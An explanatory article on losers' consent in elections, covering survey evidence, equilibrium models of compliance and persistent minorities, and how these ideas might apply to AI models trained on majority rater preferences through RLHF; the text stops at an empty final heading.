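# Losers' consent and AI systems optimized for majority approval

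## What losers' consent is and how an AI is trained for approval

Losers' consent is the willingness of people who did not get the outcome they wanted to accept it and keep obeying the system that produced it. Political scientists developed the idea for elections, since a democracy will not last long if the losing side rejects every result. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a related problem because companies train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their outputs, and raters disagree. The developer has to turn conflicting ratings into one standard of behaviour, so some people get a system that behaves as they wanted and others do not. Research on election losers and research on disagreement among raters have developed largely separately, so most comparisons between the two are inferences.

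### The consent of election losers

The term "losers' consent" goes back to Nadeau and Blais (1993), in *Accepting the Election Outcome*, a study of the Canadian federal election of November 1988. The Conservative government had signed a free trade agreement with the United States, the Liberal majority in the Senate had held up the bill, and the prime minister called an election on the matter, which the Conservatives won. When interviewers asked Canadians whether the result had given the government the right to implement the agreement, 93% of the winners and 58% of the losers said yes. The other 42% of the losers had not necessarily turned against democracy. Nadeau and Blais point out that some Canadians may have wanted a referendum on so large a question, and that others may have objected to first-past-the-post voting.

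In their 2005 book *Losers’ Consent*, Christopher Anderson, André Blais, Shaun Bowler, Todd Donovan and Ola Listhaug compared 18 older democracies with 15 post-Communist countries. They found weaker support for the political system among losers on every dimension they examined, according to the project's page at the Peace Research Institute Oslo. *Losers’ Consent in a Deliberative Assembly* notes that winners and losers also diverge outside elections, when a referendum or a panel of experts decides.

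Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish satisfaction with the system, acceptance of one decision, and compliance with it. Most surveys have measured satisfaction, by asking people how satisfied they are with the way democracy works in their country. The winner-loser gap is the difference between winners and losers in that satisfaction, or in their trust in the system. Blais, Bol and Plescia (2026), in *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?*, object that this measures consent only indirectly, because a citizen can think that democracy works badly without wishing to contest any result. The gap can also open without a fall in losers' support. In established democracies, Esaiasson (2011), in *Electoral Losers Revisited*, found that winners typically grow more supportive after an election while losers at least keep their earlier level of support.

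Surveys need a separate question to measure whether people accept a decision. *Emotions, Cognitions and Moderation*, a study of the 2016 Brexit referendum, surveyed 1,514 people in the United Kingdom in the second week after the vote on whether the government should accept the result and leave the European Union, or refuse it and hold a second referendum. Of the Remain supporters, 37% said it should accept the result. Their answers were only loosely related to their satisfaction with British democracy. Among Remain supporters, 57% of those who accepted the result were satisfied, but so were 37% of those who did not. The question is an imperfect measure of acceptance because the referendum did not legally bind the government, so a well-informed respondent could ask for a second vote without rejecting any rule.

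Compliance is conduct, such as paying the tax or obeying the new law, and people comply for reasons that have little to do with consent, including fear and habit. Blais, Bol and Plescia came closer to measuring conduct than most surveys do. They showed 5,370 Germans five invented election results each and asked how acceptable each result was and how likely they would be to join a protest against it. Respondents placed 55% of the results below the midpoint of the acceptability scale but leaned towards protest against only 23%. So in most cases where people found a result unacceptable, they did not expect to protest. These answers still describe intentions, and someone who protests lawfully against a government may obey every law it passes.

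All of these attitudes depend in part on outcome favourability, which is whether a decision matches what a person wanted, whatever their reason. A taxpayer who opposes a defence budget to save money and a pacifist who opposes it on principle both face an unfavourable outcome if it passes. Procedural fairness is how fair the way of deciding is, apart from the result. People do not fully separate the two. *S.I. 3 Effects on losers*, an appendix to a set of experiments on messages about being a good loser, uses the term "outcome favorability effect" for the difference between winners and losers in how fair they think a decision was.

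### Believing in a right to rule and having one

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision or decider has a rightful claim to be obeyed, whether or not the claim is in fact rightful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive concept to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when those who live under it hold certain beliefs about it. The entry contrasts this with a normative concept. For the philosopher Joseph Raz, for example, a state that gets people to act as it directs is an effective authority, but it is legitimate only if it actually has the right to rule that it claims.

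People can be wrong about whether a government has the right to rule. They may think officials stole an honest election, or be sincerely devoted to a ruler who has no right to power. Surveys and experiments can detect only what people believe. People who refuse consent are not always at fault, however. The encyclopedia cites Tommie Shelby's point that institutions often lack legitimacy from the standpoint of oppressed minorities, who rightly see the social order as unjust.

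*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) applies the descriptive concept of legitimacy to AI. AI systems already rank speech, filter job applicants and triage claims. For Abiri, this power is legitimate when the people subject to it widely believe that its exercise is rightful. (Abiri credits this definition to the political theorist David Beetham, but in the passage that the encyclopedia quotes, Beetham also requires that people be able to justify the power in terms of their beliefs.) Legitimacy is therefore separate from alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right objectives safely, and Abiri thinks that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis. Conversely, a developer who trains a system to win approval may strengthen people's belief that its power is rightful without making that power any more rightful.

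### How developers train a model on human approval

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns to predict text from a huge body of human writing. At that stage it tends to reproduce whatever the writing contains, including abuse, so developers train it further. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of using human judgments for this. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among the companies that adopted it.

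The work begins with comparisons. A rater, often a hired crowd worker, sees a prompt and two outputs from the model and picks the one that better meets some criterion, such as helpfulness. The developer pools many such choices and fits a reward model to them, that is, a model which gives each output a score. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the standard recipe, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference. In words: every output has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers output A to output B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. In symbols:

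$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

Strengths have to be positive. It is convenient to write each one as the exponential of a score $r$ that can take any value, so that $p_A = e^{r_A}$, and the formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

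Suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 60 choose A. The best-fitting scores put A ahead by the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41 points. The scores don't show who the other 40 were or how strongly they objected. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. They argue that when people really do disagree, fitting the reward model amounts to aggregating preferences, much as a voting rule does. Many developers lose even more information by reducing the raters' answers to a majority label before fitting the model, so the 60–40 split is recorded simply as a win for A.

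In the last step the developer trains the language model itself, by reinforcement learning, to produce outputs that score highly. There is a brake on this, because a model that chases the score without limit can drift far from sensible text. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of output $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors high scores. The ideal solution multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales them so they sum to one.

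Suppose A and B are the only two outputs in the example and are equally likely at the start. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred it. With $\beta$ at 5 it gives A 88% of the time, and with $\beta$ at 10 about 98%, so B, which 40 of the 100 raters preferred, appears in roughly one in 59 replies. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can turn a small gap in scores into a large shift in behaviour. This shift favours the majority's choice when there are two outputs, but with many outputs the scores behave more like a points-based voting rule and need not favour the output that would win every head-to-head majority vote. RLHF therefore only approximates a majority-approval objective, which is a training goal that rewards an AI system for outputs or policies that most raters or voters prefer.

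Whether a rater in the minority of a 60–40 split has lost a vote depends on why the developer collected the ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case a dissenter has misread what the designers want. They may instead provide evidence about a fact or about a community's opinions, in which case a dissenter is one data point among many. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the population, to settle how the system should behave. Only a rater with this authority resembles a voter, and Coyne thinks that it requires both a random or representative pool of raters and the designers' agreement to be bound by the raters' judgments.

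Coyne then makes one of the few direct links between RLHF and the problem of losing voters. On a common view, majority rule gives even those who disagree a reason to comply, particularly when votes on other issues give them more chances to be in the majority. Coyne notes that some philosophers doubt this. Elections also differ from RLHF in that the losers could vote, whereas most people affected by the finished model never rated anything. Developers have often hired their raters through platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork.

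### Three ways to lose to an AI

Losing matters least when a chatbot answers each user separately. A user whose tastes differ from the raters' gets replies that are blander, more cautious or more opinionated than they would like. But they can rephrase the request, give the chatbot standing instructions or switch to a competitor, and one user's satisfaction does not depend on another's. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group choosing a restaurant. The group can split up instead of taking a minority somewhere they really dislike, and developers can likewise build several AI systems for people with different values.

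Using separate AI systems for different groups is not always possible. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a US federal government that wants a single system affecting all its citizens, where adopting two would amount to dividing the country. A privately run search engine or a moderation system on a dominant platform comes close to this. In these cases, people lose when the shared model behaves in a way they object to and they have to live with it, even if they never use it directly. Separate systems may also divide people needlessly or conflict with one another.

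An AI that allocates goods or sets rules for a group creates literal losers. For example, a family may stay on the waiting list while another gets the flat, or a village may be barred from drawing water on its neighbour's day. Evidence about election losers applies most directly to these people, because they lose something definite to somebody else and the authority expects them to comply. It applies poorly to a dissatisfied chatbot user, who is more like a customer. Even for allocation the match is imperfect, because a person may lose under a rule that most people approved or through a single decision that nobody voted on.

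No leading model is a pure majority-approval system in any of these settings, because developers also train on written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, a language model picks which of two outputs fits them better, and these choices replace human comparisons in fitting the reward model. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training towards the values in a published constitution, and says that crowd workers contribute "preference selection" and safety testing. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic also reports good results from training on machine-written documents about that constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably.

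OpenAI also mixes its sources. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, it lists material from users, human trainers and researchers, as well as public and licensed data, and says that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. It attributes better alignment in GPT-6 Astra to changes ranging from the choice of pre-training data to the grading of outputs during reinforcement learning.

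Written principles and expert judgment make a model's behaviour depend less on what most raters prefer, but they don't settle who loses, because somebody has to choose the principles. Halpern and colleagues describe a constitution as itself the product of aggregating preferences at a higher level, and add that someone must still use discretion when its principles conflict.

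## Theory: why a losing side accepts a result

The losers of an election are often strong enough to resist the result by force. A defeated government still commands the army and the police until it leaves office, and a defeated opposition may have millions of supporters. The political scientist Adam Przeworski (1991) defined democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections", and many later theorists have tried to explain why the losers accept defeat.

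Przeworski argues that a losing party accepts an election result when doing so serves its interests. The result is temporary because the losers keep the right to compete again, so a party with good enough prospects may do better by waiting than by fighting now. If the winners also do better by holding the next election than by cancelling it, neither side has a reason to break the rules while the other keeps them. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. A democracy in this condition is self-enforcing, meaning that it survives without a higher power to make the parties comply.

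### The loser's choice in numbers

Suppose a party gets 10 units of benefit in each period it holds office and 4 in each period it does not. Resistance, such as a coup or a revolt, yields an average of 6 per period after accounting for the chance of failure and the damage from fighting. The party values a benefit in the next period at 0.9 times the same benefit now (a discount factor of 0.9). It has just lost, and it has a chance $p$ of winning each later contest.

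If the party accepts the result, it gets 4 now and expects $4 + 6p$ in each later period. The weights on the later periods (0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on) add up to 9, so accepting is worth

$$4 + 9(4 + 6p) = 40 + 54p$$

Resisting is worth 6 now and 9 × 6 later, or 60 in all. The party therefore accepts only if $40 + 54p$ is at least 60, which requires $p$ to be at least 20/54, or about 0.37. With $W$ for the payoff from winning, $L$ for losing, $R$ for resisting and $\delta$ for the discount factor, the general condition is

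$$p \ge \frac{R - L}{\delta\,(W - L)}$$

One party's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing. If both face these same payoffs, each has to win between 37% and 63% of the time, or one of them will prefer to fight.

The numbers are invented, but they make it easy to see what moves the threshold:

| Change to the example | Lowest chance of winning at which losers accept |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 |
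| Losing pays 5 instead of 4 | 0.22 |
| Losing pays 5 and winning pays 9 | 0.28 |
| Resisting yields 5 instead of 6 | 0.19 |
| Each result stands for four periods | 0.51 |

The first factor is turnover. Losers comply more readily when they have a real chance of winning soon. Some evidence in Przeworski's *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999) fits this. It reports that democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. They were most stable when the head of government changed more often than once every five years but less often than once every two. These are correlations, and Przeworski adds that they are much weaker than the effect of income. By then, no democracy had fallen in a country with a higher income per head than Argentina had in 1976.

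Parties can also stop expecting turnover. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* (2023) describes how one party's attempt to overturn a result leads its opponents to doubt that they could ever win again under that party's rule. In the example, their estimate of $p$ drops below 0.37 and they stop complying too.

Making losers better off also lowers the threshold for accepting a result, even when the winners pay for it. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued in 1960 that it matters less which side governs in a rich enough country, but that groups facing serious losses will try to keep office by any means (quoted in SSRC's *Anxieties of Democracy and Distribution*). *Democracy as an equilibrium* (Przeworski 2005) puts more weight on what people could lose by fighting. In its model, parties propose ways to redistribute income, observe the election result, and then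 either comply or try to set up a dictatorship. Democracy lasts in developed societies because people there have too much to lose by turning against it.

In the example, a government can lower the threshold as effectively by making resistance more punishing as by improving the losers' lives. A prosperous economy can lower it, but a secret police force can too, without making the losers any better off.

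### Whose losses a stable system has to limit

Most democratic constitutions do not last. Those adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years, according to Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast's *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (2012). In *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules* (2025), Rodriguez and Weingast argue that all successful democratic constitutions limit the stakes of power, so that no powerful group feels it must go outside the constitution to protect itself. They argue that a constitution more responsive to majorities raises these stakes and is therefore less stable.

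Their argument favors protecting groups that can disrupt the system, which may not be the groups that most deserve protection. Stanford University's *American Civil War Project* treats the American election of 1860 as a case in which the stakes were too high for the losing side to accept the result. Lincoln's victory threatened the slaveholding economy, and eleven of the fifteen slaveholding states seceded. A settlement that kept the slaveholders' consent would have come at the expense of the people they enslaved, who had no vote and no say in its terms.

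James Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006) sets out a version of Przeworski's model that makes the link with force explicit. Two parties, the rich and the poor, can share power through elections or fight once for permanent control, and fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. Suppose it destroys 30%, and the rich would win 80% of the time. Fighting is then worth 56% of full control to the rich (0.7 × 0.8) and 14% to the poor (0.7 × 0.2). The rich therefore accept elections only if they expect to win at least 56% of them, while the poor accept elections if they expect to win at least 14%. A peaceful equilibrium can still be very unequal, because each side settles for about what it could have gained by fighting.

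### What elections add to a coin toss

Fearon objects that this model does not explain why anyone would hold an election. If the aim is to take turns in power, the parties could toss a coin, weighted to match their military strength. If they can divide the benefits of government and dislike risk, they would do even better by agreeing on fixed shares.

Przeworski has two replies. The first is that no agreement on shares could cover every future question, and a permanent ruler who decided the questions left open could use that power to weaken the other side until the agreement was worthless. The parties therefore settle what they can and take turns controlling the rest. The second is that voting, unlike a coin toss, shows how many people would fight and over what. Przeworski calls this "flexing muscles", and concedes that votes are a poor guide to the outcome of a war once professionals do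 the fighting. Fearon is unconvinced by the first reply, because it still makes an election only a very elaborate way to randomise.

In Fearon's own model, elections matter because citizens know too little about how a ruler treats others. The ruler decides how much of a fixed sum to share among many citizens and keeps the rest. Protesting is a burden, and it removes the ruler only if enough citizens join in. When each citizen sees only their own share and small protests go unnoticed, the ruler keeps everything in every equilibrium, and nobody protests because nobody expects the others to.

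Elections solve this problem in two ways. Everyone knows the date, so everyone can see when a ruler cancels the vote, and each citizen can expect the others to react. The count combines what citizens know separately about how the ruler has treated them. Under these conditions, they can get as much from the ruler as they could if they saw every share. Elections also save lives and property when citizens cannot tell bad government from bad luck. Without a vote, they have to rebel in some bad years even against an honest ruler, or the threat of rebellion would deter nobody. With a vote, they can dismiss the ruler and fight only if the ruler refuses to go. Fearon's published version (2011) keeps the central idea that a known electoral calendar helps citizens coordinate.

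### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, describes policing rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler who violates one group's rights may survive if the other groups stay quiet, and can offer them a reason to. The groups are safer if each will resist a violation of any other's rights. But people have different interests and ideas of what their rights are, so they may never agree on when to act. A limit on a ruler holds only if enough citizens recognise the same act as a breach and expect others to recognise it too.

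A written constitution can help by giving people a common reference point. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, include such focal points, along with lower stakes, in what a lasting constitution needs. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend the argument to law in general. In their model, ordinary people enforce the rules by withdrawing cooperation or damaging an offender's reputation. This works only if they share a scheme for deciding what deserves punishment, and some institution has to state a scheme that is clear, stable, open and universal.

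Rulers can exploit citizens' need for a shared signal to rebel by moving slowly. Fearon describes elected leaders who charge an opponent with a crime, buy a newspaper, then pack an electoral commission, with no single step large enough to serve as that signal. Election monitors can help by announcing clearly that a vote was fraudulent, although rival monitors who disagree may add to the confusion.

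### Groups that always lose

A persistent minority is a group that loses most decisions and has little prospect of winning later ones. In the worked example, with $p$ at zero, accepting is worth 40 and resisting is worth 60. The group complies only if its payoff from losing rises to 6, if repression lowers its payoff from resisting to 4, or if the two payoffs meet somewhere in between. In this model, the majority has reason to prefer generosity to repression only if generosity takes fewer resources.

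Philosophers have asked what such a group can complain of when its members have equal votes. In *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, Ingham and Kolodny (2023) imagine 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters who vote repeatedly on white supremacy. All the white voters always vote for it, and all the black voters always vote against it. The policy oppresses the black voters, and as a group they never decide anything. It is harder to show that a single black voter has less power than a single white one. A standard measure of voting power, the Banzhaf index, measures how likely one vote is to be decisive if everyone else votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way. It gives every voter the same power because it ignores how people actually vote. Some philosophers conclude that members of the minority are unlucky but no less powerful than members of the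 majority.

In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), Arash Abizadeh rejects that conclusion. He argues that people have more power when many others are disposed to vote as they do on a broad range of issues, even if they have no influence over those others. Members of a persistent minority can therefore have less power even when everyone has an equal vote, and political equality may require institutions that depart from majority rule, such as federalism.

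Ingham and Kolodny reply that a person's power depends on what would happen if that person acted differently. If one white voter switched sides, the other 2,000,000 would still outvote the minority, and the switcher would join the losers. To credit that voter with more power, one has to suppose that whatever changed the voter's mind would also have changed every other white voter's. They compare this with a man who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it. Rain usually follows his prayers, but he has no power to make it rain.

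This is a strong objection to Abizadeh's claim about individuals, but it does not answer the complaints that the policy is oppressive or that the minority has no power as a group. The remedy depends on which complaint is at issue. A veto could give the group power over decisions, whereas a guaranteed minimum level of welfare for its members could limit how badly they fare even if the group kept losing every vote.

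Charles Beitz and Thomas Christiano discussed persistent minorities earlier, in their theories of political equality. Christiano distinguishes the problem from majority tyranny, in which a majority uses its votes to impose serious or repeated losses on a minority. Even when a majority treats a minority in the way it thinks is right, the minority may never get to live under arrangements that make sense to it. A Duke University thesis, *How to Justify Democracy to the “Constant Losers”*, looks beyond votes and argues that fairness to such groups depends on whether they have a voice in politics.

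### Compliance from a sense of duty

A rival explanation is that people obey results because they think they ought to. Przeworski describes one version, in which people who freely take part in a vote are then obliged to respect it, whatever it decides. He rejects this partly by citing the jurist Hans Kelsen's argument that the equal worth of individuals does not imply that the majority should prevail. He also knew of no evidence that taking part makes people comply. He concludes in *Why do Political Parties Obey the Election Results?* that self-interest is a sufficient explanation and that cultural explanations are highly unlikely.

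Other evidence gives the duty view more support. Hadfield and Weingast cite research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others finding that people are more likely to comply with legal rules when they believe the rules treat them fairly. But a person can feel fairly treated without having voted. The research also concerns individuals' compliance with the law, while Przeworski's model concerns organised parties that could overthrow a government. Duty might explain why most voters accept a defeat even if calculation explains why their leaders do.

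The philosopher John Rawls thought that an agreement based on interest alone, which he called a *modus vivendi*, would break down when the balance of power shifted. The equilibrium theorists can answer that their bargain already allows for parties to gain and lose power. A large and lasting shift would still undo the bargain, because one side's chance of winning would fall below the threshold.

The same calculation can include both motives. If the losing party in the example values keeping to the rules at 1 unit a period, it needs only a 0.19 chance of winning to accept the result, instead of 0.37. If it values this at 2 units, it accepts even with no chance of winning. Compliance by a party that expects to win next time therefore reveals little about its motives. Groups that lose repeatedly and could easily resist provide a better test, because self-interest alone would lead them to resist.

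### Retraining compared with elections

Przeworski, Weingast and Fearon built their models for governments, so applying them to a widely used AI model is an inference. The winners of an election take office, but when raters disagree about a chatbot's behaviour, the majority gets more of what it likes while the developer keeps control. Fearon's ruler and citizens are therefore a closer match than two parties that alternate in power, and the central question is why the developer would care about the losers.

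Retraining gives the losers another chance, since a new version can correct what people disliked in the old one. But an election comes at a known time under known rules, while a developer decides when to retrain, whose ratings to use and how much weight to give them, and can change all of this without asking the losers.

Their chance of winning the next round may also be very small. Suppose that the earlier 60–40 split between outputs A and B holds across the population, and that the developer adopts whichever output most raters choose. If each retraining uses a new random sample of 100 raters, B's supporters have about a 2% chance of forming a majority. With 1,000 raters the chance is practically zero. Both figures are far below the 0.37 in the worked example, and more careful sampling makes a stable minority more certain to lose. These people can win only if opinions change or the developer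 adopts another rule. They may be in the majority on other questions, as Coyne notes, but that helps little if all their disagreements with the majority follow from one thing, such as their religion.

The losing side would also find it hard to organise. Each user sees only their own conversations, much as each of Fearon's citizens sees only their own share. Someone who gets an evasive answer about their faith cannot easily tell whether they worded the question badly or the model treats everyone of that faith the same way. Public tests of how a model treats different groups could turn private experience into common knowledge, which is part of what an election does. A published constitution, such as Anthropic's, could help people agree on what counts as a breach. Neither would be enough unless users could also penalise the developer, for instance by cancelling subscriptions together. Small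 successive updates would be as hard to organise against as a slow attack on an electoral system.

Persuasion is also harder for a dissenting rater than for a defeated party. The party can spend years arguing with the people who will vote next time, but the rater typically cannot reach the other raters and can only hope that public argument will change the views of later raters or the company.

Chatbot users can often leave, which most citizens cannot easily do. If a competitor offers them something better, the developer has a reason to improve what they get. But their departure may hurt users who share their preference and stay. Suppose 60 users prefer A and 40 prefer B. If 20 of those who prefer B leave and the developer collects later ratings from the remaining 80 users, support for A rises from 60% to 75% although nobody has changed their mind. People subject to a government's allocation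 system may have no competitor to turn to. They are also less likely to comply out of duty if that duty depends on having taken part, because few of them will have supplied ratings.

Quiet compliance is weak evidence of consent in such cases. If resistance in the worked example yields 3 instead of 6, a group that always loses will keep complying for 4 units a period. The citizens in Fearon's model stay passive even while they receive nothing. David Hume made a similar objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by remaining in its territory. A man carried aboard a ship while asleep, Hume wrote, does not consent to the captain's authority merely by staying on board when he can leave only by jumping into the sea. High usage and few complaints are better evidence of consent when people can easily object or switch. A developer or government could test for consent by offering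 an easy appeal or a usable alternative and counting how many people take it.

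## Surveys of election winners and losers

Surveys can test some of these theories because they record how people regard their political system after a win or a defeat. Researchers usually count a respondent as a winner if the party they voted for entered government, and as a loser if it did not. They compare the two groups' satisfaction with democracy, which is usually higher among winners. Political scientists disagree about whether a country's institutions can narrow this gap, whether repeated defeats widen it, and how closely the gap reflects willingness to accept a result.

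### Power-sharing and the winner-loser gap

Anderson and Guillory (1997), in *Political Institutions and Satisfaction with Democracy*, asked whether losers are more satisfied with democracy in countries where they keep some influence. They combined surveys from eleven European democracies with Arend Lijphart's index, which runs from majoritarian democracies such as the United Kingdom, where a single party usually controls the government, to consensus democracies such as the Netherlands, where proportional elections lead to coalitions and parties have to bargain. Losers were less satisfied than winners, but the more consensual the country, the more satisfied losers were and the less satisfied winners were. Power-sharing may therefore narrow the gap partly by making winners less satisfied.

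Lijphart drew on this work to estimate that the gap was over 16 percentage points smaller in a typical consensus democracy than in a typical majoritarian one. Twenty years later, *Consensualism, Democratic Satisfaction, Political Trust and the Winner-Loser Gap* (van der Meer and Kern, 2019) reviewed the research that followed and found the evidence inconclusive. Some studies confirmed the pattern and others found no difference between types of democracy. One found that oversized coalitions and direct democracy narrowed the gap but proportional voting did not. In another, the effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for economic inequality. Few countries have changed their electoral systems substantially, so most of this research compares countries that also differ in many other ways.

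Losers are also harder to identify under power-sharing. The UK Independence Party won 12.6% of the vote in 2015 and less than 0.2% of the seats. The Dutch Freedom Party won 13.1% of the vote in 2017 and 13.3% of the seats. Neither party entered government, so the usual method counts both sets of voters as losers, although the Dutch voters gained substantial representation in parliament. Van der Meer and Kern cite research in which voters' satisfaction depended on whether their party had any seats and whether it led the government, while joining a coalition as a junior partner made little difference.

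### Learning to lose

The 2005 book *Losers' Consent* used the European Values Study of 1999–2000 to compare older and post-Communist democracies. Losers supported even the core principles of democracy less than winners did. According to PRIO, the Oslo institute that ran the project, the book argues that losing does more damage in new democracies because people there have not yet learned to lose. Voters for the formerly ruling Communist parties supported the democratic system less than other voters did, which is unsurprising, since the old system had guaranteed their parties victory. Yet they had at least as much confidence in parliament as other voters, perhaps because their parties could carry on the fight there.

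In *Learning to Lose*, Anderson and Mendes (2005) examined whether losers were also more willing to protest. They used surveys from 17 democracies, most of them conducted in 1996, and scored respondents' "protest potential" from 0 to 10 based on whether they had attended protest meetings and demonstrations and whether they would do so. Losers scored higher than winners, and the difference was larger in newer democracies. These results held after controlling for satisfaction with democracy, so dissatisfaction alone does not explain them. Anderson and Mendes suggest that the difference is larger in new democracies because losers there are less sure of getting another election and have more hope of changing a system that has not yet settled. The first reason fits Przeworski's argument that the prospect of another contest encourages losers to comply.

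The score gives more weight to intentions than to conduct. While 61.3% of respondents said they would attend a protest meeting, only 16.7% said they had done so. Protest meetings are also an ordinary part of democratic life. Italy had the highest average score and Japan the lowest, and both are established democracies, so a high score is poor evidence that people would reject an election.

### Losing more than once

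Anderson and Mendes measured how long a country had been democratic, not how often a particular person had lost. *Consenting to Lose or Expecting to Win?* (Chu, Chang and Wu 2014) is a chapter on changes in voters' winner-loser status over time. The distinction in its title explains why repeated defeats matter. If people accept a loss only because they expect to win later, each further defeat should make them less willing to accept the next.

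The evidence on the effects of repeated defeat is mixed. *Losers' Consent* reported that repeated defeats reduce support for the system, with an especially large drop after the second consecutive loss. *The winner-loser gap in perceptions of electoral integrity in Germany* (2022) used surveys from before and after the 2021 federal election and found that losers thought the process less fair than winners did. The gap was particularly large for people who had lost two federal elections in a row.

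Kern and Kölln (2022), in *The consequences of repeatedly losing on legitimacy beliefs*, reached a less gloomy conclusion, finding that people who lost twice were no less satisfied with democracy than people who lost once. Repeated losers had 2.1% to 7.1% less political trust than people who lost only the first of two elections, but that group had just won the second. They were not necessarily less trusting than people who lost only the second. These results fit a reaction to the latest defeat better than a grievance that builds up over time.

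None of these studies isolates a persistent minority. Supporters of a large opposition party can lose two elections and still have a good chance of winning the third, whereas members of a small religious group may expect to be outvoted for the rest of their lives. If losers consent because they hope to win later, the surveys could understate the effect of permanent defeat. They are an equally uncertain guide to how people would react if every retraining of a majority-trained AI system overrode their preferences.

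### Which results Germans would accept

Blais and colleagues' March 2024 survey of Germans shows what makes an election result acceptable. The survey described hypothetical outcomes by each party's share of seats in parliament and in the cabinet, and by which party held the chancellorship. A computer varied each party's share of seats in parliament around its standing in recent polls, then randomly chose parties that together had a majority to form the government.

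Respondents rated each outcome from 0 (not acceptable at all) to 10 (completely acceptable). Those who rated an outcome below 5 also rated how likely they were to join a protest against it. The researchers assumed that everyone else had no intention of protesting. More than half of the ratings below 5 were 0.

The parties in government mattered far more than anything else the researchers tested. These are the estimated effects of changing one feature while holding the others constant:

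| Change in the invented result | Acceptability (0–10) | Likelihood of protest (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite party's share of the cabinet rises from 0 to 50% | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Most disliked party's share of the cabinet rises from 0 to 50% | −2.2 | +2.1 |
| Favourite party holds the chancellorship | +1.4 | −1.1 |
| Most disliked party holds the chancellorship | −1.0 | +1.6 |

Dislike was the stronger influence in three of the four comparisons. The exception was the chancellorship, where a favourite party's success raised acceptability slightly more than a disliked party's success lowered it.

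Just over half of the respondents disliked the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) most, and 27% chose the Greens. When the AfD was in government, Green supporters' average acceptance fell from 5.52 to 2.46 and their likelihood of protest rose from 1.39 to 4.95. AfD supporters reacted much less to a government that included the Greens, with acceptance falling only from 5.02 to 4.42. On average, AfD supporters were more accepting than any other party's supporters. Some respondents who rejected outcomes may have wanted to protect democracy from a party they considered dangerous to it. Blais and colleagues acknowledge this motive but did not measure it.

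By contrast, the structure of the outcome hardly mattered. The researchers tested the number of parties in parliament and in government, whether the largest party governed, how far apart the coalition partners were ideologically, and how familiar the coalition was. Respondents slightly preferred coalitions with fewer and more like-minded parties, but even these effects were at most about 0.2 points for a typical change (one standard deviation), compared with 0.7 to 0.8 points for the most disliked party's cabinet share.

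This casts some doubt on the idea that power-sharing softens defeat. If people valued inclusive government for its own sake, they should have found broader coalitions more acceptable, but they did not. A coalition that brings in a voter's favourite party may also bring in the party they most dislike. Based on the estimates in the table, a cabinet split equally between those two parties is about 1.5 points less acceptable than one that includes neither.

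However, the two findings do not strictly contradict each other. Anderson and Guillory compared countries with different institutions, while all the German respondents lived under the same proportional system. The German survey therefore cannot show how those respondents would have felt about losing under majoritarian rules. The researchers also held each party's performance constant when they estimated the effect of structure. If power-sharing helps losers mainly by giving their own party some cabinet seats, that benefit appears in the table as an effect of party success.

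Invented results also leave out much of what happens in a real election. Nobody had campaigned, no leader had conceded, and respondents did not have to give up time or risk arrest to protest. The computer could combine parties that would never agree to govern together, which may have made the outcomes less acceptable than real ones in Germany usually are. Respondents found 55% of the outcomes unacceptable and leaned towards protesting against 23%, but these figures apply only to this set of outcomes and do not predict how many Germans would reject a real result.

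### A widening gap

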